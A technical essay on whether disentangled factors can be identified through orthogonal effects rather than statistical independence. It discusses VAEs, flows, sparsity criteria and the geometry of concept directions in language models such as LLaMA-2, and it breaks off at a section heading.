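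Suppose two coordinates have overlapping effects, so that raising either one brightens many of the same pixels. If a picture is noisy, slightly raising the first coordinate and slightly lowering the second would explain it almost as well. The errors in the two coordinates should therefore be negatively correlated, but a diagonal covariance matrix can't represent this. This makes the VAE's objective worse, and training can improve it by changing the decoder so that the effects no longer overlap.

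Allen expresses this through the best possible covariance matrix Σ for a given picture. If the decoder assumes Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each pixel, and its second derivatives are small,

Σ⁻¹ ≈ I + (1/βσ²) E[JᵀJ],

where β is the weight from the β-VAE and the average is over q(z|x). The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ are the inner products between the decoder's columns. A diagonal Σ can therefore be the best choice only if these inner products average to about zero.

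The two columns at 60 degrees show how much is at stake. With β = 1 and σ² = 0.01, and treating the decoder as linear near the picture, the best Σ⁻¹ has 101 in both diagonal positions and 50 in the others. The ideal errors would have a correlation of about −0.5. The best diagonal approximation lowers the objective by

½ log(101² / (101² − 50²)) ≈ 0.14.

This nearly equals the IMA contrast for these columns, and the two become equal as σ² approaches zero. So when pixel noise is small, a VAE's objective already includes something very like the IMA penalty.

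Allen compared linear VAEs with diagonal covariance matrices to ones with unrestricted covariance matrices, using five random starting points for each. Both kinds learned the data distribution about equally well, but only the diagonal ones learned perpendicular columns, and this took them longer than learning the distribution. Allen also reports a 2019 experiment by Rolinek and colleagues on nonlinear VAEs, which found that the decoder's columns were closer to perpendicular with diagonal covariances and that this went with better disentanglement. The next section describes a more direct test, in which Simon and colleagues removed the diagonal restriction from a β-VAE.

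This account also explains differently why a larger β can help. Higgins and colleagues attributed the benefit to pressure towards independence. Allen shows that, for the usual kinds of decoder, raising β is equivalent to assuming more noise in the pixels. The encoder's distributions then widen, so the pressure towards perpendicular columns applies over a larger region around each picture. The extra assumed noise also explains why the reconstructions become blurrier.

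Although a diagonal covariance favours perpendicular columns, Allen acknowledges in *Disentangling Disentanglement* that it need not produce them. Allen also asks why VAEs do not disentangle more reliably, given that Locatello and colleagues found inconsistent results across runs. One possible reason is that the formula constrains only an average of the inner products over the encoder's distribution, so the products can be positive at some points and negative at others.

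### From orthogonal effects back to independence

Allen goes on to argue that orthogonal effects lead back to statistical independence. When a decoder turns latent coordinates into pictures, the density of a picture is the density of its coordinates divided by the volume |J|, because stretching a region spreads its probability more thinly. If the columns are perpendicular, this volume is the product of their lengths. If the latent coordinates are also independent, their joint density is a product too, so

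p(x) = p(z) / |J| = ∏ᵢ p(zᵢ) / ‖∂f/∂zᵢ‖.

The density of the pictures therefore splits into one part for each coordinate. Changing one coordinate moves the picture along a curve, and the curves for different coordinates cross at right angles. Allen calls the parts statistically independent components of the data. If the data consist of such components, a VAE fits best when its components match them, and the diagonal covariance encourages the VAE to represent each one with a separate coordinate.

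Allen's theorem assumes that

- the latent coordinates are independent standard Gaussians;
- different coordinates always produce different pictures, and the decoder is differentiable almost everywhere;
- the columns are exactly perpendicular at every point.

Independence is thus an assumption as well as a conclusion. Any invertible decoder would preserve the independence of its coordinates, whatever the angles between the columns of its Jacobian. If the columns are orthogonal, the decoder's change in volume is also the product of their lengths, but the length of one column can still depend on the other coordinates. For example, if we describe points on a plane by their distance r from a centre and their angle, the two columns are perpendicular, but the column for the angle has length r. The part of the density for the angle therefore also depends on the distance.

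Allen's argument therefore supports independence as a criterion only when the factors are already independent. Allen proves that a VAE will find a unique answer when the decoder is linear and its columns have different lengths, but only conjectures something similar for nonlinear decoders.

If the factors are correlated, the argument can favour the wrong coordinates. When we observe height and foot length directly in standard units, they have orthogonal effects, and so do size and proportion, but only size and proportion are also independent. A linear VAE with the usual prior can therefore satisfy both conditions only by learning size and proportion.

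### Does orthogonality depend on the camera?

Whether two effects are perpendicular depends on how we measure the observations. Suppose a two-pixel camera points at a wall lit by a lamp. Brightening the lamp raises both pixel values equally, so the column for brightness is (1, 1). Moving the lamp to the left raises the left pixel value and lowers the right one by the same amount, so the column for position is (1, −1). The inner product of the columns is 1 − 1 = 0, so the two effects are perpendicular in these measurements.

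If we double the sensitivity of the left pixel, the columns become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with inner product 4 − 1 = 3. The angle between them falls from 90 to 53 degrees, and the contrast rises from 0 to 0.22, although the lamp has not changed. Its brightness and position are as easy to set separately as before, and their statistical dependence in the data is the same, so the result changes only for the orthogonality criterion.

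The same thing happens with height and foot length. Size and proportion have perpendicular columns when both measurements are in standard units. In centimetres, with standard deviations of 10 cm for height and 1.5 cm for foot length, the columns for size and proportion are (7.1, 1.1) and (7.1, −1.1), which are only 17 degrees apart. So whether size and proportion meet the contrast's criterion depends on the units of measurement.

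If we replace the observation x with Ax for some invertible matrix A, the inner product of columns u and v changes from uᵀv to uᵀAᵀAv. Every pair of perpendicular columns stays perpendicular only if A is a rotation or reflection, perhaps combined with an equal rescaling of all the measurements. Gresele and colleagues prove that rotations and reflections don't change the contrast, and Galperin and Köthe's pixel shuffling is an example of such a transformation. But for any two columns that are not parallel, some choice of A makes them perpendicular. If the generator is linear, the same A works at every point. Orthogonality would therefore exclude very little without a fixed scale of measurement.

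Some factors pass the orthogonality test on any reasonable scale. The object and background in the five-pixel picture affect different pixels, so their columns stay perpendicular however we rescale each pixel. Height and foot length pass in both centimetres and standard units for the same reason. This suggests using the stricter condition in Matthes and colleagues' family, which requires factors to act on entirely separate pixels. That condition still holds after unequal rescaling, which can break orthogonality. But it would exclude the lamp's brightness and position, and it fails if we mix the pixels together, as many image formats do. Most rotations mix pixels too, so they break the stricter condition even though they preserve orthogonality.

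Ghosh and colleagues' result suggests that the choice of scale may matter less when there are many measurements. If we double the sensitivity of half the pixels in a 10,000-pixel picture, the standard deviation of the cosine between two random directions rises only from 0.010 to 0.012, so the directions remain almost perpendicular. But this again assumes that factors act in random directions, which the two lamps on the wall do not.

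The best reply is to divide each measurement by the standard deviation of its noise. An amplifier that doubles the left pixel's signal also doubles the noise already in it, so this division would turn (2, 1) and (2, −1) back into (1, 1) and (1, −1). Distances between pictures then reflect how easily we can tell them apart. A VAE would make this correction if its decoder had the right noise level for each pixel, but the formula above uses the same σ² for all of them.

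This removes the arbitrary choice of units, but the result still depends on the instrument. If we replaced the left sensor with a less noisy one, the lamp's brightness and position would no longer have orthogonal effects, even on the corrected scale.

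## Can orthogonality recover correlated factors?

When a program measures height and foot length directly, in standard units, the generator is the identity function, which returns its inputs unchanged. As we saw, height and foot length then have orthogonal effects however strongly they are correlated, but size and proportion also have orthogonal effects.

In fact, turning the axes through any angle θ gives another pair with perpendicular columns. At a correlation of 0.8, the covariance of the new pair is

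0.8 cos 2θ.

This falls to zero at 45 degrees, where the coordinates are size and proportion. Orthogonality alone therefore allows every rotation. Adding independence leaves only one pair of linear coordinates, apart from order, sign and scale, but it is the wrong pair.

Limits on the measurements can provide another way to choose the axes. Suppose we leave out everyone more than two standard deviations from the average in height or foot length, and every remaining combination can occur. In units of standard deviations, height and foot length then fill a square, and rotating the axes by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees makes some combinations of the new coordinates impossible.

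The table compares three pairs of coordinates. The first row refers to the population without limits.

| Test | Height and foot length | Size and proportion | Height and relative foot length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically independent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Orthogonal effects | Yes | Yes | No |
| Every combination possible, given the limits | Yes | No | No |

Factorised support alone was not enough, because the swirled square from an earlier section also allows every combination. But the swirl bends the grid lines so that they cross at only 29 degrees at some points halfway between the centre and the sides. Orthogonality therefore excludes the swirl, though the square support is still needed to exclude the rotations.

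As before, this works only with limits. Without them, we could apply an S-shaped curve to any pair of perpendicular coordinates, including size and proportion, and squeeze the whole plane into a square. Even with limits, the corners that provide the evidence are nearly empty at this correlation.

### What Simon and colleagues assume

Simon and colleagues, who define factors by their orthogonal effects, illustrate the remaining ambiguity with a ball on a field. We can describe its position by two distances, x and y, measured along the sides, or by its distance and direction from a fixed point. The two quantities have orthogonal effects in both descriptions. On a rectangular field, only x and y allow every combination of values, because the ball can be further away in some directions than in others. On a field shaped like a slice of a ring around the fixed point, only distance and direction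 would. The preferred description therefore depends on where the ball can go.

Their theorem for correlated factors makes five assumptions:

1. *A smooth, invertible generator.* Different factor values produce different observations, and the generator is real-analytic, which means that its behaviour near one point determines its behaviour everywhere.
2. *Orthogonal effects.* The columns of the Jacobian are perpendicular at every point.
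3. *No purely joint variation.* Take two generators that could both explain the data, and compare the directions of their columns at the same observation. If the angle between them stays the same when any one factor varies alone, it must also stay the same when several vary together.
4. *A smooth extension to the boundary.* After we rescale each factor to run from 0 to 1, the generator remains smooth at the extreme values, and none of its columns shrinks to zero there.
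5. *All combinations possible.* Each factor has a limited range, and after separate rescaling the factors fill a square, a cube or the equivalent in more dimensions.

Under these assumptions, any two generators that produce the same data have the same factors, up to reordering and rescaling each factor separately. For bounded factors, the fourth assumption means that the generator must extend smoothly slightly beyond the range of the data. If the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, the fifth assumption is unnecessary.

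Simon and colleagues compare factors that meet the fifth assumption to sliders that someone can move separately, and call the assumption a non-causal counterpart of intervention. The assumption allows one factor to cause another. For example, if one switch sets a second switch to match it but fails 10% of the time, all four combinations of on and off occur. If it never fails, the two switches always agree, and no method could separate them using that data alone.

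They use orthogonality to define a factor, not as a property to check in each dataset. This definition does not depend on human labels, but it may differ from what we mean by "factor". For example, it does not count the brightnesses of the two overlapping lamps from earlier as separate factors.

### Why the two grids must line up

We can picture the proof with two factors. Lines of equal height and lines of equal foot length form a grid over the data, and any rival pair of coordinates forms a second grid. In each grid the lines cross at right angles, so at every point the second grid is simply turned through some angle relative to the first. The proof shows that this angle is the same everywhere:

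1. Both grids cover the same region, and the sides of the region are the extreme values of the coordinates in both. Each side is therefore a line in both grids.
2. Along a side, the angle between the grids must be a multiple of 90 degrees. It can't jump from one multiple to another, so it stays constant.
3. Two sides meet at each corner. Starting from the corner, the angle does not change as either coordinate varies alone, and by the third assumption it does not change when both vary together.
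4. Because the generators are real-analytic, an angle that is constant near one corner is constant everywhere.

The two grids therefore run in the same directions everywhere, so each rival coordinate depends on only one factor. The proof for more factors uses the edges and corners of a cube in the same way.

The argument doesn't depend on how often each combination of factor values occurs, so it allows any correlation. But it starts from the sides and corners of the support, where strongly correlated data are scarcest.

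### Two attempts to break the theorem

Angle-preserving maps are an obvious source of counterexamples, because they keep perpendicular columns perpendicular. In three or more dimensions, Liouville's theorem limits them to combinations of shifts, rotations, reflections, changes of scale and inversions, which turn a sphere inside out. No combination that needs an inversion maps a cube onto itself. Simon and colleagues use this to show that, for angle-preserving generators, knowing the shape of the support identifies the factors up to the rotations and reflections that leave the shape unchanged. For a cube, these only reorder or reverse the factors. A ball looks the same after any rotation, so its shape gives no information about the axes.

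Two dimensions allow many more angle-preserving maps. The Riemann mapping theorem lets us map the inside of a square onto a disc without changing any angles. We can then map the disc onto itself in a way that moves its centre, and map the result back to the square. This gives a curved grid whose lines cross at right angles and which still covers the whole inside of the square. (Simon and colleagues call the family of such disc maps infinite-dimensional, but three numbers are enough to specify any member, apart from a reflection.)

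These maps fail at the corners. A disc map is fixed by where it sends three points on the disc's edge, so if all four corners of the square land on corners, the map must be one of the square's eight rotations and reflections. Any other map sends some corner to a point along a side, where it opens a right angle into a straight line. Near that corner it behaves like squaring a complex number near zero, which doubles angles, so its derivative there is zero, which the fourth assumption rules out.

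However, orthogonality requires only that the grid lines cross at right angles, and many maps that change other angles meet that requirement. Let x and y be height and foot length, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and define

u = x + 0.1 sin(πx) cos(πy).

The second coordinate, v, is constant along the curves that cross the lines of equal u at right angles. The value of u is 0 everywhere on the left side of the square and 1 everywhere on the right. The lines of equal u meet the top and bottom at right angles, so v is constant along each of those sides. Every combination of u and v occurs, and the grid is smooth up to the boundary. But u depends on both factors. For people in the middle of the height range, it falls from 0.6 to 0.4 as foot length rises from its minimum to its maximum. At the centre of the square, the new grid is turned about 17 degrees from the old one.

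This pair meets every assumption except the third. The angle between the two grids is zero along the sides of the square and changes only when we move away from both sides at once. Replacing 0.1 with other small numbers gives infinitely many such pairs. Orthogonal effects and a full set of combinations are therefore not enough to identify height and foot length, even when the generator is the identity.

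Simon and colleagues defend the third assumption by appeal to independent causal mechanisms. If a change appeared only when several factors varied together, it would come from a mechanism that belonged to none of them. That is a reason to prefer height and foot length here, since their columns never change direction. But the assumption only rules out having both of two generators in the same class of models, without specifying which one to leave out. It is also much harder to interpret than orthogonality, and there is no obvious way to tell whether the process that produces ordinary photographs satisfies it.

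### Flows with and without the penalty

Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalising flows on simulated data with three, six or nine factors. The factors were independent in half the datasets and dependent in the other half. They used two kinds of generator, one that preserved angles and one that had perpendicular columns but did not preserve angles in general. For each combination, they trained 30 flows with the IMA contrast as a penalty and 30 without it.

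When the factors were dependent, the flow learned their joint distribution with a second network instead of assuming an independent prior, which removes the pressure towards size and proportion. Simon and colleagues also mixed a fixed distribution with full support into the learned one, so that the model never ruled out a combination of factors.

All the flows fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. Flows with the penalty often recovered them almost perfectly, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. The table gives average results with six independent factors, the case for which Simon and colleagues also trained VAEs. The disentanglement score is higher when each coordinate helps predict only one factor.

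| Model | Correlation with true factors | Disentanglement score |
|---|---|---|
| Flow without the penalty | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Flow with the penalty | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| VAE | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.89 | 0.68 |

This is good evidence that orthogonality can separate dependent factors when its assumptions hold. But the dependent datasets made the task easier, because Simon and colleagues typically drew a quarter of each one evenly from the whole range of combinations. The factors were therefore independent in about 2,500 of its 10,000 points. In the height example, nobody would have the least likely combinations.

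The penalty also doesn't enforce the third assumption. A flow that learned a grid like u and v would have a contrast of zero and fit the data perfectly. So many flows recovered the factors anyway that something else seems to have steered them away from such grids, perhaps a preference for simpler functions in the networks or the training method.

Some runs failed, more often with nine factors. Simon and colleagues attribute most failures to a learned support that had folded over on itself. They added another penalty to keep points near the boundary in the right place, which requires some prior knowledge of the support's shape. They also computed every column of the Jacobian at each training step. This is too slow for images, although the random-column estimate that Galperin and Köthe used would reduce the computation.

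### Removing the pressure from a VAE

A second experiment asks whether orthogonality or independence explains the success of VAEs. Simon and colleagues begin by pointing out that an ordinary flow with an independent prior already penalises dependence. Its training minimises

KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) = TC(z) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)),

which contains the same total correlation as the VAE's penalty. Yet ordinary flows generally do not disentangle. A VAE also has an encoder with a diagonal covariance matrix, which favours perpendicular columns, as an earlier section explained.

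They therefore trained a β-VAE and then replaced its diagonal Gaussian encoder distribution with a normalising flow, which can represent correlated errors. With this change, perpendicular decoder columns no longer give any advantage. They kept the prior, the network design and the rest of the training procedure the same. Averaged over ten random seeds, the disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D. Four other measures also fell on both datasets.

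If independence produced disentanglement, the flexible model should have done at least as well, because it can match the independent prior more closely. The result therefore counts against Higgins and colleagues' explanation of β-VAE and supports Allen's.

The change may have had other effects, though. A flexible distribution can be skewed or have several peaks, and then the average code for a picture may describe it poorly. Flexibility may also change how much information each coordinate carries, and a value of β that suits the simple encoder need not suit the flexible one. Measuring the angles between the decoder's columns in both models would test the explanation more directly. Scores also varied widely between seeds, with the ordinary β-VAE scoring 0.53 ± 0.30 on Shapes3D. Because the factors in both datasets were independent, the experiment shows that orthogonality helps a VAE but not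 that it helps with correlated factors.

### Stronger conditions on what each factor affects

Matthes and colleagues are more pessimistic about orthogonality. They point out that, without further statistical assumptions, the factors can be recovered only up to an affine map, which can include a rotation, even if the generator meets Horan and colleagues' strict assumption of local isometry. One example is height and foot length with the identity generator.

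*Mechanistic Independence for Identifiable Disentanglement*, a set of slides on the work, gives computers and desks as an example of dependent factors because they tend to appear in the same pictures. To separate such factors, Matthes and colleagues replace orthogonality with four other criteria, most of which concern the pixels each factor affects.

| Criterion | Requirement | A picture that meets it | A picture that fails it |
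|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint effects | No pixel responds to two factors | Two cups standing well apart | One cup partly hiding the other |
| Non-nested effects | Neither factor's pixels all lie within the other's | Two lamps whose pools of light partly overlap | A desk lamp lighting part of a wall that a ceiling light covers completely |
| Sparsity gap | Mixing the factors always increases the number of effects on pixels | Two lamps that share a third of their pixels | Two equally bright lamps that share two thirds of their pixels |
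| Vanishing interactions | The effect of changing one factor does not depend on the other | Two lamps sliding along separate rails, whose light adds up | A lamp's brightness and the colour of the paint it shines on |

Disjoint effects require the product of two columns to be zero at every pixel, whereas orthogonality requires only that these products sum to zero.

To see how a sparsity gap works, imagine a wall that fills a row of ten pixels. One lamp lights pixels 1 to 6 and another lights pixels 5 to 10, so the Jacobian for their brightnesses has 12 non-zero entries. If we replace one of its two columns with the difference between them, and the lamps are equally bright where they overlap, the entries for pixels 5 and 6 cancel but the other eight remain. The other column still has six, which makes 14 in total. Every other mixture also has more than 12 non-zero entries, so a program that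 looks for the sparsest Jacobian will find the two lamps.

If the second lamp lights pixels 3 to 8 instead, the lamps share four pixels. The difference now has only four non-zero entries and the total falls to 10, so the program would return the mixture. When each factor is represented by one number, a gap is guaranteed if each factor shares fewer than half of its pixels with the others.

If interactions vanish, the generator's mixed second derivatives are zero, so the picture is a sum of separate contributions from each factor. This condition is useful only if some of the contributions are nonlinear. If every pixel increases linearly with each lamp's brightness, the effects still add up after any linear mixing, and the criterion doesn't distinguish the lamps from a mixture of them. A lamp that slides along a rail changes the pixels nonlinearly, so its position can be identified. A more general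 version permits simple interactions and rules out only higher-order ones, but Matthes and colleagues consider the necessary derivatives impractical to compute.

For each criterion, they proved that a learned generator meeting it must recover the true factors. The theorem for non-nested effects also requires that the learned Jacobian have no more non-zero entries than the true one, and that mixing factors not make their effects cancel by accident.

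A factor in this theory can have several dimensions. In a photograph of two people, each person could be one factor, with height and foot length as two of its dimensions. Such a factor must be *irreducible*, meaning it doesn't split into smaller parts that would themselves satisfy the criterion. If each person's hat and shoes affected separate pixels, a program could group one person's hat with the other's shoes and still satisfy the criterion, so the hats and shoes would have to count as separate factors.

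In the height example, disjoint effects and the sparsity gap both select the right pair, height and foot length. The Jacobian for that pair has two non-zero entries, while the Jacobian for size and proportion has four. Neither criterion needs limits on the measurements, and both would give the same answer at any correlation below 1. But they succeed because we assumed instruments that measure height and foot length separately. If the instruments measured size and proportion, both criteria would select that pair instead.

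### Shadows, reflections and overlapping objects

Ordinary pictures often break the stricter conditions. Matthes and colleagues list shadows, reflections, transparency and partly hidden objects as cases where one pixel depends on two factors, so the factors' effects are not disjoint. Requiring vanishing interactions generally rules out shadows, reflections and partly hidden objects too, and allows transparent objects only if the colours mix exactly additively and nothing bends the light.

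Requiring non-nested effects allows more overlap, such as a shadow or a reflection, as long as each object also affects some pixels that the other does not. An object visible only as a reflection in another can fail this condition, because the other object may affect all the same pixels. The sparsity gap also allows substantial overlap, but it is hard to predict when it will hold for factors with several dimensions.

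A program also can't easily search for the Jacobian with the fewest non-zero entries, because small changes to the network rarely make an entry exactly zero. Matthes and colleagues therefore tested a smoother penalty from earlier work, the *compositional contrast*:

Σₙ Σ_{i<j} ‖∂fₙ/∂zᵢ‖ · ‖∂fₙ/∂zⱼ‖,

where fₙ is one measurement and zᵢ and zⱼ are two factors, which may have several dimensions. The penalty is zero only when the effects are disjoint. The question was whether minimising it would still find the factors when their effects overlapped somewhat.

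They generated data with two, three or five factors and varied the share of measurements that more than one factor affected. They trained autoencoders with the penalty at two strengths, using five random seeds. When the overlap was small, the autoencoders reliably recovered the right factors. As the overlap grew, more runs got stuck in poor solutions. The factor values came from a standard Gaussian distribution, so independence could not have identified them. But factors drawn this way are also uncorrelated, so the experiment did not test the claim that correlation does no harm, which rests on the theorems.

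### Do the two papers disagree?

Simon and colleagues say that orthogonality makes factors identifiable without independence, while Matthes and colleagues say that orthogonality requires extra assumptions about the distribution. These claims are compatible, because the requirement that all combinations can occur is itself an assumption about the distribution. It concerns only the support, so it is much weaker than independence, but it supplies the extra assumption that Matthes and colleagues say is needed. In the height example, both papers imply that we can't rule out any rotation until we assume a square support.

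In practice, the two approaches require different data. Simon and colleagues allow two factors to affect all the same pixels, as a lamp's brightness and position do, but they need information about extreme combinations of the factors. Matthes and colleagues limit the overlap between effects but need much less variation in the factors. Around every combination that occurs, the data must also include small, separate changes in each factor. To extend the result from small regions to the whole dataset, they also require the support to have no holes and, roughly, no gaps when we hold one factor fixed.

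A slanted ellipse satisfies these conditions even though it leaves two corners of the square empty. A C-shaped support fails them because, at some heights, it would contain people with very short feet and people with very long feet but nobody in between. The program could then use different scales for height in the two groups.

For strongly correlated factors, the data requirements of Matthes and colleagues are therefore easier to meet. But whether two factors share pixels depends on the scene and how we record it, and collecting more data will not reduce the overlap.

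### Correlated concepts in trained encoders

The methods so far train a generator or a decoder. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Visual Embeddings with Minimal Distributional Assumptions*, start instead with a pretrained encoder, perhaps from an image classifier, and look for separate concepts in its output. They assume the output is a linear mixture of the concepts, so the task is to find the matrix that undoes the mixing.

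We can't inspect the generator here, because it is whatever process produced the images, but Leemann and colleagues argue that the encoder reflects its structure. The encoder's Jacobian has one row per output, listing how sensitive that output is to each pixel. Suppose an ideal encoder has one output per concept and ignores image changes unrelated to the concepts. If different concepts affect separate pixels, the rows of its Jacobian have nonzero entries at separate pixels too. If the concepts have perpendicular effects, the rows are perpendicular.

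This suggests two ways to look for the right matrix. Requiring the rows to involve separate pixels identifies the concepts up to order and scale, whatever their correlation. Requiring only that the rows be perpendicular still allows some rotations, so Leemann and colleagues also require two images between which the strength of each concept's effect changes by a different ratio.

For example, suppose two concepts have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) for one image and (2, 0) and (0, 1) for another. A 45-degree rotation keeps the rows perpendicular for the first image. For the second it gives (2, 1)/√2 and (2, −1)/√2, whose inner product is 1.5, so the second image rules out this rotation. If both strengths had doubled, the rotated rows would have stayed perpendicular. With height, foot length and the identity generator, the strengths never change, so orthogonality can't rule out any rotation.

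This condition avoids the need for a full set of combinations only because the assumption of linear mixing already excludes every curved alternative. In one test, the colours of the floor and background were correlated. The best VAE had mixed them, and applying ICA to its output did not separate them, but the search for separate pixels did. Leemann and colleagues tested their methods on more than 300 sets of encoder outputs and report that these methods outperformed existing ones even when the concepts were correlated or the assumptions about the images did not hold exactly.

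### Factors that affect measurements in varied ways

Nguyen and Fu (2025), in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, object that exact orthogonality is often hard to justify, and that requiring factors to affect separate pixels is too strict when every factor affects every measurement. They propose requiring instead that the rows of the generator's Jacobian differ enough from one another. Each row lists how one measurement responds to all the factors.

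With two factors, we can plot each measurement as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the two factors. All the points must lie inside a diamond with its corners on the axes. A rubber band stretched around the points must enclose the largest ellipse that fits inside the diamond, and it may touch that ellipse only where the ellipse touches the diamond. In practice, each factor must dominate at least one measurement that it raises and one that it lowers. There must be at least twice as many measurements as factors.

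Height and foot length with the identity generator fail this test because there are only two measurements. Suppose we also measure the gap between a person's head and the top of a doorway, and the empty space in a shoe of fixed length. The four rows are then (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the corners of the diamond, and the condition holds.

To find the factors, Nguyen and Fu maximise the volume that the columns span,

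average of log det(JᵀJ),

while requiring perfect reconstruction and limiting the sum of the absolute values in each row. If this limit is 1, height and foot length satisfy it and span an area of 2. The rows for size and proportion are pairs such as (1, 1)/√2, whose absolute values add up to 1.41. To meet the limit, we have to shrink both columns by that factor, and the area falls to 1. The method therefore prefers height and foot length, and neither their correlation nor the shape of their distribution enters the calculation.

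The true columns are perpendicular in this example, but the condition doesn't require that, and it allows every measurement to respond to every factor. It still excludes some clearly separate causes. Turning up a lamp never makes a pixel darker, so the brightnesses of two lamps fail both this test and the orthogonality test. They pass the sparsity test if the lamps share fewer than half their pixels.

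## Are separate concepts orthogonal inside language models?

Researchers who study language models also describe separate concepts as orthogonal, referring to directions inside the model. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text, and it represents each word as a long list of numbers. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a concept such as whether a word refers to a man or a woman corresponds to one direction in the space of these lists. The step from "king" to "queen" should then point the same way as the step from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several concepts for which the hypothesis fails, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

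The previous two sections described right angles between changes in an observation, such as the changes in pixels produced by height and by foot length. In this section, the right angles are between the model's learned internal vectors, so they don't necessarily show how either concept changes a text.

### Concepts that can vary freely

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the idea a causal form. The models they consider turn the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x), and have a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to

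exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" calls two concepts *causally separable* if every combination of their values gives a well-defined output. Gender and language are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English versus French and English versus Russian are not, because no word can be French and Russian at once. This criterion is much like Woodward's independent fixability, applied to a model's output.

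Park and colleagues find a concept's direction by averaging the differences between pairs of words that differ only in that concept. This keeps correlations in the text from affecting the direction. If French texts were mostly about men, a classifier trained to detect French might rely partly on masculinity, but the differences between "king" and "roi" and between "queen" and "reine" would not include it. However, the method needs suitable pairs. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that truthfulness has none, and that a single pair can fit several concepts.

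### The causal inner product

Whether effects on observations are orthogonal depends on how we measure the observations. Inside a language model, this choice is even more open because training does not determine it. Suppose word vectors have two entries, with gender direction (1, 0) and language direction (0, 1). If we replace every word vector γ = (a, b) with (a + b, b) and every text vector λ = (p, q) with (p, q − p), the product λ · γ is still pa + qb, so the model makes exactly the same predictions. But the two directions are now (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart.

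The same thing happens if we multiply the word vectors by any invertible matrix A and the text vectors by the transpose of A's inverse. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same.

Park and colleagues therefore choose the inner product to suit the concepts. A *causal inner product* is one that makes every pair of causally separable concepts perpendicular. Finding one directly would require the directions of a great many concepts, so they estimate it from the vocabulary:

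⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, with each word counted once. This amounts to *whitening* the space, which means stretching it until the word vectors vary equally in every direction, and then measuring angles in the ordinary way.

To derive the formula, Park and colleagues assume that a word drawn at random from the vocabulary has statistically independent values on causally separable concepts, though their proof needs only zero correlation. Knowing that a random word is French, for instance, barely helps in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. They make no such assumption about running text, where separable concepts may well be correlated. Even with this assumption, their theorem leaves one free number per dimension, and they set all of these to 1 without a principled reason.

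Height and foot length give an example where the assumption fails. If the vocabulary consisted of people instead of words, each person's vector could be their height and foot length in standard units, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two. A change in height alone has direction (1, 0), and a change in foot length alone has direction (0, 1). The formula gives a cosine of −0.8 between these directions, an angle of 143 degrees, while the directions for size and proportion are exactly perpendicular. So this estimate of a causal quantity can be wrong in the same way as a search for independent coordinates.

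### The test on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the idea on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, which represents each of the 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary with 4,096 numbers. They used 27 concepts, including verb endings, plurals, gender, capital letters and pairs of languages, with 4 to 63 word pairs for each. The word pairs lined up with their concept's direction much better than random pairs did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

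Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular. The exceptions tended to be related in meaning. For example, verb forms overlapped with other verb forms, and language pairs with other language pairs. The ordinary inner product also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular in LLaMA-2, but only the causal inner product did so in Gemma-2B, a newer model.

They also added the gender direction (converted into a direction for text vectors) to λ(x) for texts such as "Long live the". This made "queen" more likely relative to "king", but hardly changed the odds of "King" against "king", so capitalisation was almost unaffected.

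The second result largely repeats the first, so it adds little separate causal evidence. The log odds of two words are λ(x) · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₂)). If we add α times the converted gender direction to λ(x), the log odds of "King" against "king" change by α times the causal inner product of the gender direction and the step from "king" to "King". If the two are perpendicular, that product is zero and the odds can't change. The intervention's new finding is that a large enough α made "queen" the most likely next word for that text.

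### Why training might produce right angles

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, asked why the ordinary inner product works as well as it does. They proved a theorem about a simplified model of language with these assumptions:

- Each word expresses one combination of yes-or-no concepts, and every combination has its own word and a positive probability.
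- A text fixes some of the concepts and leaves the others open.
- The model has learned the relevant probabilities exactly.

A graph shows which concepts depend on each other, and the theorem applies to two concepts that are separated in it. Changing the first concept in a word shifts the word's vector, and the text's vector shifts when the text reveals the second concept. According to the theorem, these two shifts are at right angles.

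Suppose that the next word is "king" with probability 40%, "queen" 10%, "roi" 30% and "reine" 20%, so "king" is four times as likely as "queen". If further context shows that the language is English, the probabilities of "king" and "queen" become 80% and 20%, and the ratio is still four. The logarithm of that ratio is λ(x) · (γ(king) − γ(queen)). Since it is unchanged, the change in λ(x) must be orthogonal to γ(king) − γ(queen).

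To conclude that the two concepts have perpendicular directions among the word vectors, we also need each concept to have the same direction there as among the text vectors. Jiang and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the usual training method, makes these directions match in a simplified part of the training problem, if the relevant vectors start out perpendicular and equally long.

Jiang and colleagues state the theorem for separated concepts, but the argument also works for dependent ones. In the example, 20% of the English words and 40% of the French words are feminine, and the step still holds. In their simulations, too, the directions were usually close to perpendicular whether or not the concepts were dependent. This is encouraging for correlated factors, because the argument relies on every combination being possible, not on independence. But it also means that a right angle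 is no evidence that two concepts are statistically unrelated. Jiang and colleagues add that real language models may not meet their assumptions, for example because different combinations of concepts can share a word.

### Random directions are nearly perpendicular too

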